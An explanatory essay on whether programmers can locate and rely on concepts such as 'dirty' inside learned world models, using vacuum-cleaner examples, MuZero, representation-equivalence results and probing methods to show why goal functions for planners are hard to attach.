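# Whether programmers can find and rely on the concepts inside a learned model, and why planning depends on it

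## Learned models, planners and concepts

Many programs, from chess engines to robot controllers, choose what to do by looking ahead. They contain a model, which predicts what would happen after each possible action, and a *planner*, which searches over actions and uses the model's predictions to pick the plan that scores best. Programmers can write a chess engine's model by hand because the rules of chess are short and exact. Nobody can write out the rules of a kitchen or a busy road in the same way, so programmers train a model on recorded data instead. A *learned model* is a program that predicts what will happen, often given an action, using parameters that come from such training.

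A learned model can predict very well even when its designers have little idea how it does so. They may not know which of its numbers represent a pedestrian, or whether any do. This is often acceptable when the model is used only for prediction. It is more of a problem when a planner has to pursue a goal about pedestrians, because the goal must refer to something the model represents.

### A planner with a hand-written model

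A vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares is a stock example in AI textbooks, and it is small enough to write out in full. Each square is clean or dirty. The machine can suck, move left or move right, and its sensor reports only on the square where it stands. With two positions and four combinations of clean and dirty, this world has eight states, and a programmer can write the whole model in a few lines:

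```
state:   position, dirty[left], dirty[right]
suck:    dirty[position] = False
left:    position = left
right:   position = right
sensor:  report dirty[position]
```

The planner is a separate piece of code. Besides the model it needs a *goal function*, written U: the rule that gives each predicted course of events a score. Let ω stand for a course of events, meaning the whole sequence of states that the world passes through, and let π stand for a policy, a rule that fixes the next action given everything done and sensed so far. The planner then follows one instruction:

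choose the policy π that maximises E[U(ω) | π]

The E stands for expectation. It is the average score of the courses of events that could follow from π, each weighted by the probability that the model gives it:

E[U(ω) | π] = Σ P(ω | π) · U(ω), summed over every possible ω

Suppose U adds up the number of clean squares after each action, with each count worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that earlier cleaning scores higher. The machine starts on the left, both squares are dirty, and there is time for three actions. The plan "suck, right, suck" leaves one clean square, then one, then two, and scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. The plan "right, suck, left" scores 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the suction works only four times in five, the better plan's expected score falls to 2.82. A policy that sucks again whenever the sensor still reports dirt averages about 2.99, which is why π is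 a policy rather than just a list of moves.

The model supplies the probabilities in this rule, the programmers supply U, and the planner does the maximising. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, likewise says that the policy, the reward and the discount (the 0.9 above) use the model's outputs but are not part of the model. It gives the example of a weather emulator, which can be a good model with no planner inside it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains a practical use of this separation: an agent that has learned one task by trial and error has to learn its policy afresh when the reward changes, whereas people who have a model of how the world works can keep it and change the goal.

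With the hand-written vacuum model, the swap takes one line of code. A programmer who cares only about the left square changes U to read `dirty[left]` and ignore `dirty[right]`. This is easy because the programmer wrote and named the variable, and knows that the rest of the model uses it to represent dirt.

### The same world with a trained model

A neural network could replace those few lines. It receives the history of sensor readings and actions, plus a proposed next action, and predicts the next reading. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function, commonly one that turns negative results into zero. The results go on to the next layer, and the last layer gives the prediction. The numbers the network computes between its input and its output are its *internal state*.

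Models meant for planning usually carry part of this state forward in time. In the design that Oh describes, an encoder compresses the current observation into a short list of numbers, a recurrent state accumulates what has happened so far, a dynamics function predicts the next compressed list, and a decoder turns that list back into a predicted observation. To predict further ahead, the system feeds its predicted state back in and repeats the step for each action in a sequence, without new observations from the real world.

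Memory matters for the vacuum cleaner because its sensor never covers both squares at once. Suppose the machine cleans the left square, moves right, and the network correctly predicts a "clean" reading for when it returns. The network's internal state must have carried the difference between a cleaned left square and an uncleaned one. That difference could be stored in a single number, or in a pattern spread over hundreds of numbers and mixed up with the machine's position, and we can't tell which from this argument.

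Training does not settle the matter, because it checks only the prediction. The training program runs the network on a recorded example and compares its output with what really happened. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error would change if each weight changed a little, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

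new w = old w − η · ∂error/∂w

Here w is a weight and η is the step size. The recorded data contain a correct value for the output but none for the numbers computed in between, so any arrangement of the middle layers that gives good outputs fits the data.

Poole and Mackworth's textbook shows the result on a problem much smaller than the vacuum world. In *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* they take a function of three true-or-false inputs, "if x then y, else z", and first build a network for it by hand with two hidden units (a unit is one number in a layer):

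h₁ = relu(x + y − 1)
h₂ = relu(−x + z)

The function relu turns negative numbers into zero. Anyone can read these units: h₁ is 1 exactly when x and y are both true, and h₂ is 1 exactly when x is false and z is true. The output layer combines them and comes within about 0.7% of the right answer. Then they train a network of the same shape on the same function. It gets within 1% in the worst case, with these hidden units:

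h₁ = relu(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
h₂ = relu(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)

With some patience, one can still work out what the trained units do. The trained h₂ is large only when x and y are both true, which is roughly how the hand-written h₁ behaves. The trained h₁ is above zero in every case except when x is false and z is true. The network depends on that distinction but marks it with an inactive unit, so a programmer looking for a unit that becomes active would not find one. Another training run can end with quite different weights. This network has only eleven parameters, while the textbook's next example, which reads handwritten digits and would count as tiny today, has 407,050.

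### Where is "dirty"?

Here, a *concept* is a distinction that a model makes about the world, such as clean or dirty, which people could name and use. An *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and states that a person or a model uses to describe the world. The ontology of the hand-written vacuum model is a position and two dirt variables, and the programmer shares it because they invented it. The ontology of the trained network is whatever distinctions its internal state makes. One of them may match "dirty" exactly, or the nearest match may be something like "the sensor will report dirt", which agrees with "dirty" as long as the sensor works.

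U therefore cannot be applied to the network's output, because U takes a course of events described in terms of dirty squares and the network produces a sequence of unlabelled lists of numbers. Does the network have a variable that plays the part of `dirty`? If so, can programmers find it? If they find it, can they write a goal in terms of it and trust that goal when a planner starts to search? The textbook network shows that programmers may not find a distinction even when the network has it, since it can be present in a form that nobody thought to look for.

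The phrase "world model" tends to blur these questions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images of a living room into motor commands. The network has a world model in their sense only if the numbers it computes between image and command contain a simplified floor plan with the robot's place on it. They note that some well-known networks are called world models because they predict how an environment will unfold, but do not necessarily contain a world model in this sense. They also write that in ordinary model-based systems the designers decide where the model sits, so there is "no mystery involved". This is true of the module's location, but a designer can know exactly which block of code predicts the next sensor reading and still not know which numbers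 inside it, if any, represent dirt.

The numbers inside a learned model are sometimes readable. Li and colleagues describe a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network had not been trained to judge this.

### Planners outside the network and planners inside it

So far the planner has been hand-written code that calls a trained model. The same is true of DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, but its predecessor, AlphaZero, plans with the known rules of the game instead of a learned model. Both choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that AlphaZero searches over true game states and computes each next position from the rules.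 MuZero searches over a hidden state that it has learned.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which is built from three trained functions. The first turns the observations so far into an initial hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts which moves look promising and how much reward is still to come. For each move in a board game, the search uses these functions to simulate 800 continuations. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go, although its search had no access to the rules. Its designers trained it only to predict rewards, values and moves, and they write that the hidden state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

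Suppose a programmer wanted AlphaZero or MuZero to win at chess without ever losing its queen. The new goal is easy to state in AlphaZero because every position in the search lists the pieces on the board, though the trained parts would need retraining to play well for it. In MuZero, the place where scores enter the search is just as easy to find, but the search passes through planes of numbers that don't explicitly list a queen or any other piece. The scores it adds up are themselves learned predictions of reward. For a planner of this sort, *access* means finding the right concept in the model and connecting it to a goal function whose place in the code is easy to find.

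A network might also learn to plan within its own layers, with no search code around it. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search on Atari video games to a single simulation, which amounts to playing the network's first choice of move. It still played well, and they suggest that the network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". But a network trained to copy the moves that a search recommends may simply have stored good responses, and we would expect it to play well without search whether it had done that or learned to plan. Li and colleagues cite reports of map-like representations in navigation agents that had no explicit model of their surroundings, but these don't show planning either, because an agent can hold a map and still choose its turns by habit.

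If a network does plan internally, programmers need to find not only its concepts but also whatever serves as its goal and the process that uses that goal. The aim of one research agenda, summarised under the heading *Natural abstractions*, is to "retarget its search": to identify the components of an AI that work like a utility function (another name for a goal function) and replace them with the user's values, expressed in concepts that the AI already has. This assumes that the goal is separate enough to swap out. Training doesn't guarantee that, just as it doesn't guarantee a variable for dirt. If goal, model and search share the same weights, programmers might read "dirty" off the network with perfect accuracy and still not know what state of the floor it was choosing its actions to bring about, and they would have no line of code in which to change that goal.

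## What reproducing a function leaves open

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output. A network reproduces a function if it gives the right output for each input, however it computes that output. For example, a printed multiplication table and a pocket calculator can give the same products up to 12 × 12, although only the calculator does any arithmetic. Either is enough for someone who just wants the products, but someone who wants to find and change the step that carries a digit needs the calculator and has to know how it works.

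More testing reduces doubt about untried inputs. But even two networks that agree on every possible input can differ in where they represent dirt, or whether they represent it at all.

### The same answers from different numbers

The simplest case is a network with one middle layer and no relu, so that each layer only multiplies and adds. Write x for the list of inputs, h for the hidden units, y for the output, and W₁ and W₂ for the two tables of weights:

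h = W₁x
y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

The output depends only on the product W₂W₁. Now take any matrix A that has an inverse, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes its effect. Then

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂(A⁻¹A)W₁ = W₂W₁

A network with weights AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, but its hidden activations are Ah instead of h.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner is p metres from its dock and has d grams of dirt beneath it. A network predicts how many seconds it will take to clean the spot and drive home, at 6 seconds per gram and 2 seconds per metre. The original network keeps p and d in separate hidden units. Its twin keeps their sum and their difference. With 3 metres to go and 1 gram of dirt, they compute:

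| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | p = 3 | p + d = 4 |
| Unit 2 | d = 1 | p − d = 2 |
| Output | 2 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 12 | 4 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 12 |

Suppose a programmer has studied the original network, found that unit 2 represents the amount of dirt, and written a goal function that scores a plan higher the lower unit 2's value becomes. With the original network, the planner cleans the floor. In the twin, unit 2's value falls as the dirt increases, so the same goal function gives the best score to a plan in which the machine sits at its dock in as much dirt as possible. The programmer could not have discovered this by comparing the two networks' predictions, because they are always the same.

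The twin still encodes the amount of dirt, but in a different form. Half the difference between its units, (4 − 2)/2, gives 1 gram, and the same formula works for any p and d. Because A has an inverse, some such calculation exists for every twin of this kind. A programmer can work it out if they know A or have enough examples labelled with the true amount of dirt.

Real networks have fewer twins, because they apply a function such as relu between the layers. Relu acts on each unit separately, so a later layer can't always undo the mixing. With p = 0 and d = 1, relu would turn the twin's second unit from −1 into 0, and the prediction would be 4 seconds instead of 6. One can still reorder the units of a relu network, or double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it, without changing any output. In the preprint *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han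 (2026) argues that transformers, the networks behind current language models, also allow some rotations of their hidden state, because the weights of the layers that read the state can be adjusted to compensate. How many rotations they allow depends on the architecture.

### How much good performance pins down

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible error on a task. Invertible matrices account for only part of the variation among these solutions, because the hidden layer can also carry information the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel it. In one toy task, where a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, the researchers chose a perfect solution whose hidden activity, when plotted, forms the shape of an elephant.

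One might hope that stricter demands on performance would rule out the elephant. Low error on new data does not, because that error depends on the product W₂W₁ and not on how the network divides the work between its layers. The same goes for robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does make a difference. If X contains all the training inputs and ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of a table's entries, the expected error under suitably scaled weight noise rises with

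‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

A network that keeps this sum as small as possible has no activity that represents elephants. The training data then determine how similar the hidden patterns are for any two inputs.

They still don't determine which unit represents the dirt. Suppose we divide the twin's hidden units by √2 and multiply its output weights by √2 to compensate. The change from (p, d) to the twin is then a pure reflection, which leaves both terms of the sum unchanged, so the rescaled twin is exactly as robust as the original network. Even the one demand that constrains the representation therefore fixes only its overall geometry, which isn't enough for a goal that reads a particular unit.

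Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activity on 1,024 training images to look like a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted label of every training image fixed, which is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs identical on all inputs. They also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding units that no later layer uses. These changes did not affect test error, but some of the altered networks got worse faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. In another simulation, they moved a linear network at random among its perfect solutions. A decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working, although the network still did its task perfectly.

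Conversely, similar geometry in two models' internal activity is weak evidence that they do the same job. Han damaged a language model and then restored its internal activity until it scored about 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the undamaged model's. The restored model's top prediction for the next word still almost never matched the original's.

An elephant appears in a network only if someone puts it there. Braun and colleagues do not address which solution training will reach, but they cite work suggesting that ordinary training favours some kinds of solution. Their digit network grouped its hidden patterns by digit before they altered it. If training reliably led to the same tidy arrangement, the other solutions would hardly matter in practice.

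### Networks that nobody has rearranged

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared networks without modifying them after training. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of ones so far was odd. Only 64 such sequences exist, and every network gets all of them right, so the 30 networks reproduce the same function.

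To find which units carry the running answer, the researchers used interchange interventions. They copied the values of selected units from a run on one sequence into a run on another, and checked whether the output followed the copied values. They tried every possible set of units. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks, and four units in one network.

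Some of this variation comes from the cut-off. In one network, the best set of three units rose past 90% between two late checkpoints, when the network already got at least 63 of the 64 sequences right. This lowered the count from four to three, though the underlying change may have been slight. But the cut-off can't fully explain why some networks concentrate the answer in two units and others do not.

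The team also tested six versions of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 *attention heads*, which carry information from one word to another. Five were trained the same way except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All six rank the right name above the wrong one about 99% of the time.

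In each of the five seed models, exactly one pair of heads was enough at the 90% cut-off, and it was a different pair in every model. The pairs are more alike than their head numbers make them look, because heads within a layer are interchangeable and numbered arbitrarily, and all five pairs have one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. At a 95% cut-off, three of the models still need two heads and the others need three. The best pair in OpenAI's own GPT-2 small succeeds only 47% of the time, and that model needs three heads even at 90%, but it differs from the others in more than its seed.

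Retraining therefore seems to have kept the rough layout but changed the details. A programmer who had found the two heads in one copy would know roughly where to look in the next, but would have to find them again, and code that referred to the heads by number would have broken.

### A skull drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger difference between networks with the same output. Its examples came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image was generated by a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Visitors picked the images they liked from a set of fifteen, and the site made altered copies of the networks that had generated them for the next round. One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull.

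The researchers rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then took a network of the same shape, gave it random weights, and trained it to reproduce the picture using gradient descent, the usual method. The reproduced picture looks identical. Since the only input is a position, a unit's activity at every possible input can be drawn as an image, so a reader can see the whole computation at a glance.

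In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained copy is a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close one eye and still leave a recognisable skull. In the trained copy, according to Kumar and colleagues, changing any single weight only distorts the picture. They call the copy's structure a *fractured entangled representation*, meaning that the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, and pieces that should be independent interfere with each other.

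A simple rotation of the tidy network's coordinates is unlikely to explain the disorder in the trained copy. The disorder remained when the researchers redrew the copy's activity along the directions in which it varies most, and when they moved many weights together in random directions. A more complicated calculation on the hidden units might still isolate the mouth.

The experiments establish results only for small networks that each draw one picture, either the skull or one of two others. The paper conjectures that large models trained in the usual way are fractured too. Part of its evidence comes from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When asked to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 was right three times out of three. When asked to total 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. GPT-3 may have had separate procedures for adding stationery and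 adding birds, but a single procedure that sometimes received the wrong numbers would fail in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, but reply that a model can be correct on every input and still have fractured internal representations. The skull does show that this is possible. Correct answers from a newer model therefore can't count against the conjecture, and testing it requires looking inside the model.

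### Predicting orbits without the force law

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to see what it can easily learn next. A network that already represents masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn a simple quantity that depends on them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new sequences with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

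They then trained it a little further, this time to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this from the two masses and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The force predictions were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits the predictions. It returned five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on neither the distance nor the other mass. A comparison model that started with the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

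This comparison isn't quite even. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy star, so a network trained on paths has little to learn that mass from. That may explain part of the failure, but it would not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the coordinates in the training data.

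Vafa and colleagues tested what the network learned after further training rather than examining its internal state directly. They chose this indirect test because a model's internal state can contain many readable distinctions, and being able to read one doesn't show that the model uses it. They found that further training did not build on the Newtonian quantities, but some combination of the network's hidden numbers might still encode distance accurately.

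They found a more specific pattern in the board game Othello. They trained networks of five types to predict the next move from the moves so far, then trained one of them further to output the whole board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. After further training, networks of all five types also tended to treat two different boards more alike when the boards had the same legal moves. Telling such boards apart does not directly help a network predict legal moves.

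### Models that keep only what planning needs

Unlike its twin, the vacuum cleaner's network could discard the amount of dirt altogether if it had a single hidden unit that stored only 2p + 6d, the predicted number of seconds. Its predictions would still be correct for every input. But the unit would hold 12 both when the machine is 3 metres away with 1 gram of dirt beneath it and when it is 6 metres away on a clean floor, so no calculation on that value could distinguish the two situations.

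For some purposes that is an efficient design. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should spend it on what the planner will use. They take a model to be a rule r for rewards together with a rule p for the probability of each next state. Let v be any function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of the reward still to come. A policy π and a model then turn v into a new function, the *Bellman update*:

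(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ·v(s′) ]

Here π chooses the action a in state s, the model supplies the next state s′, and γ is the discount, 0.9 in the earlier vacuum example. The update looks one step ahead: it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads. Let T_π be the update with the true model and T̃_π the update with a learned one. The learned model is *value equivalent* to the true one, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

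T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

A learned model can pass the test and still be wrong about where an action leads, as long as every v in V has the same expected value at the wrong destination as at the right one. Adding policies or functions leaves fewer models that pass, and with all policies and functions included, only a perfect model passes. In the two-square vacuum world, which has eight states and three actions, eight functions are enough to determine the true transition probabilities, if none is a weighted sum of the others and the test covers every action. With fewer functions, many wrong models may pass.

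Grimm and colleagues compared this approach with the standard one, in which a model learns to predict every transition as well as it can. In several small test environments, planning with the value-equivalent models gave better policies, particularly when the models had little capacity. Discarding information can therefore make a planner better at the goal it was built for, but it causes problems when somebody wants to give the planner a different goal.

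### The broken vase

The definition above compares two models that use the same list of states, so by itself it doesn't merge any states. Merging becomes possible when a system also learns its own description of the state, as MuZero does. Grimm and colleagues count MuZero among the systems their principle describes, though they say the fit takes "some abuse of notation".

MuZero's training shows what its hidden state has to contain. The program advances that state through K steps, using the actions that the player really took, and after each step it compares its predictions with targets. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives the quantity that training minimises:

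ℓ = Σₖ [ CE(π̂ₖ, πₖ) + CE(v̂ₖ, vₖ) + CE(r̂ₖ, rₖ) ], for k = 0, …, K

CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly a prediction matches its target. The symbols with hats are the network's predictions of the policy, the value and the reward after k steps. Their targets are the moves the search recommended, an estimate of the reward still to come, and the reward that followed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the function that predicts the next hidden state has no explicit target.

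Suppose a household robot learns in this way and earns a point for each parcel it delivers. There is a vase in the hall, and breaking it never loses the robot a point or slows a later delivery. The rewards, values and best moves are then the same whether the vase is whole or broken, so the network can give both situations the same hidden state h without making any of its predictions worse. If it does, the predicted futures are also the same for any sequence of actions, because the next hidden state depends only on h and the action.

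Later the owner decides that vases matter and writes a new goal function g over the hidden state. If the network has merged the two situations into the same hidden state h, every possible g gives both the same score, g(h). No calculation on h can distinguish them, whereas with the linear twin the right calculation existed and the programmer had to find it.

The network doesn't have to merge them. The formula doesn't reward erasing the vase either, and a large network may keep it by accident. Programmers can also train a model to keep such details. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes MuZero models for two board games and three Atari games with an extra decoder trained to redraw the observation from the hidden state. They played the board games slightly better than ordinary MuZero models, with mixed results on Atari, so keeping the picture need not make play much worse. Because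 the decoder changed the training, these experiments can't show what an ordinary MuZero model keeps. And even when a decoder can redraw the vase from the hidden state, the owner still has to find out which numbers to use in g.

The owner could attach a separate vase detector to the robot's camera, but it would work only for the present moment. The search has to compare possible futures, and an ordinary MuZero represents these only as hidden states, with no image for the detector to examine. A more thorough fix is to add the vase's condition to the training targets and retrain, which enlarges the set V in the terms of Grimm and colleagues. This works for any concept that the designers can think of in time and measure.

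Even a hidden state that keeps information about the vase may not give good predictions for a new goal. In experiments reported in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), Jinke He found that the model struggled to evaluate policies other than those it had met in training. This gives reason to doubt a later claim in *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's systems, that what MuZero's model internalises "generally converges to reality through training". MuZero's search still works because the network's suggested moves steer it towards actions for which the model is more accurate. A robot that has to protect a vase may need routes that the old goal gave it no reason to try, and the old suggestions would steer its search away from them.

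## What makes a concept accessible

For the owner of the parcel robot, a hidden state that keeps the vase is only a start. People who say that a network "represents" a vase, or dirt, may mean any of five things, and evidence for one of them doesn't establish the rest:

| Claim about "dirty" | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Clean and dirty squares never give the same internal state | Look for any function, however complicated, that recovers the answer |
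| Decodable | A simple, known function of the internal state gives the answer | Train a small probe and try it on new examples |
| Used | The network's predictions depend on what that function reads | Delete it and see whether the predictions change |
| Editable | Changing it changes the predictions that should follow, and no others | Transplant it from another run and compare the output with what the concept requires |
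| Dependable | The reading stays correct in the states a planner may bring about | Try it in situations unlike those used to find it |

An *accessible concept* is one that programmers can locate in the model's internal state, read, test by intervention, and depend on in the situations where they will use it. A high probe score is evidence for only some of these properties.

### Encoded but not decodable

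A network can encode a concept without having learned anything. If it copied its whole input into its internal state, it would encode everything that anyone could work out from the input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different internal states, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Such an untrained transformer therefore encodes whatever its input text determines.

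Programmers need a way to get the information out. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a concept from the internal state, and the simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the internal state and w is a list with one weight for each number in h. The dot means the probe multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products. The constant b shifts the total, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the square is dirty. To fit the probe, a programmer records internal states from situations where the right answer is known, then adjusts w and b, but not the network's own weights, until p is close to 1 for the dirty cases and close to 0 for the clean ones.

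A linear probe draws a flat boundary through the space of internal states, so it can miss information those states contain. Suppose the network keeps two numbers, h₁ and h₂, each either 1 or −1, and the square is dirty exactly when they are equal. The probe classifies the square as dirty when w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b is positive and clean when it is negative. Getting both dirty cases right requires w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b to be positive, so their sum, 2b, must be positive. Getting both clean cases right requires w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b to be negative, but their sum is also 2b, which would then have to be negative. No linear probe can therefore get all four cases right, and the best one gets three.

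### Black and white, mine and yours

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an example of this problem in a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, without ever receiving a picture of the board. The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Small neural networks did this much better than linear probes, which did poorly, so the transformer seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

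In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabeled each piece as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes could then read the board well.

The rules of Othello suggest why. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The network predicted moves for both players in turn, so it had to distinguish the mover's pieces from the opponent's, but didn't need their colours. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A piece is black exactly when m and t are equal, which is the case where a linear probe fails. A colour probe fitted only to positions with Black to move would have worked on those positions, because "black" and "mine" then mean the same thing, but it would have given the wrong colour for every piece on White's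 turns.

A failed search may therefore mean only that the programmer looked for the wrong variable. This could easily happen with the vacuum cleaner's network. The hand-written model has one variable for the left square and one for the right, but a network might instead represent "dirt here" and "dirt on the other square". To recover the state of the left square from those, a probe must also use the machine's position, and no linear probe can combine the three correctly in every case. A programmer who looked only for "left" and "right" might conclude that the network had no memory of dirt.

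### Probes that work out the answer themselves

If a linear probe fails, a more powerful one may succeed by computing the concept itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the internal state has lost nothing from the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, a large probe that receives a record of everything the vacuum cleaner has sensed and done can learn to keep track of dirt, even if the network it is attached to does not.

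This may not matter to a programmer who only wants a correct reading, since a goal function can contain any code, including a second learned function. But the programmer then has to check that function too, and still knows no more about what the model's predictions depend on.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe can do alone. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the internal state of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison they made up a *control task*: every word in the vocabulary got one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared. English contains no such pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*:

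| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically equal on the real task, but the large one can learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer's small lead may exist only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

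Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to this kind of control because it gives each word a single fixed tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, so it differs from the real task in more than whether the labels are real. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how briefly the labels can be described to someone who already has the internal states, so a complicated probe counts against the result.

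A control also has to be able to use any shortcut available to the main probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a language model's written reasoning will work. Transplants from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so the controls could use position too. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

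Random labels can expose memorisation by a probe, but they can't distinguish between two real properties that always occur together. If the sensor reported dirt on exactly the dirty squares in the recorded data, then "dirty" and "the sensor will report dirt" have the same labels. A probe trained for one is identical to a probe trained for the other, with the same accuracy and selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the network genuinely encodes the property in question.

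### Decodable but not used

Suppose now that the network holds two copies of "dirty", h₁ and h₂, each 1 for dirty and −1 for clean. Its later layers use only h₂. A programmer fits a probe that happens to use h₁, with w₁ = 5 and all its other weights zero. On a dirty square it gives σ(5), or 99.3%, and it classifies every square correctly. Then the programmer changes h₁ from 1 to −1. The probe now classifies the square as clean, but the network still predicts that the sensor will find dirt, because h₁ does not affect that prediction.

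Li and colleagues think this could easily happen in practice, because an internal state with many numbers gives a linear probe many ways to pick out a simple fact that the network never uses.

This matters even to a programmer who only wants to read "dirty", not change it. Training corrects errors in h₂ because they make the predictions worse, but nothing in training keeps h₁ accurate, and another round may erase it.

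To test for use, the programmer can delete what the probe reads. For a linear probe, that means subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

The network then finishes its computation from h′. In the two-copy network every prediction stays exactly the same.

### The 2025 definition of a world model

The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025 builds on these ideas about probes. It divides a network into two stages: f₁ turns an input into an internal state, and f₂ turns the internal state into an output. Let w now stand for the state of the real world, o(w) for the observation that the network receives, and m(w) for a simplified description of the world, such as a floor plan or a list of dirty squares. The internal state contains a world model if a readout function g satisfies

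g(f₁(o(w))) = m(w)

In words, reading the internal state gives the same answer as observing the world and simplifying the observation. Both g and m must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise one could choose any g, call its output a "model", and find a model in every network.

Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out uninteresting cases. They call the model *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not by itself show that the network derived it. The model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output either. If a network's task is to report whether a review is favourable, we would expect to find that information just before the answer.

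These two conditions matter for judging whether a network has done something impressive, but less for access. A programmer can use a concept that is easy to read from the predicted output, and may even prefer such a concept.

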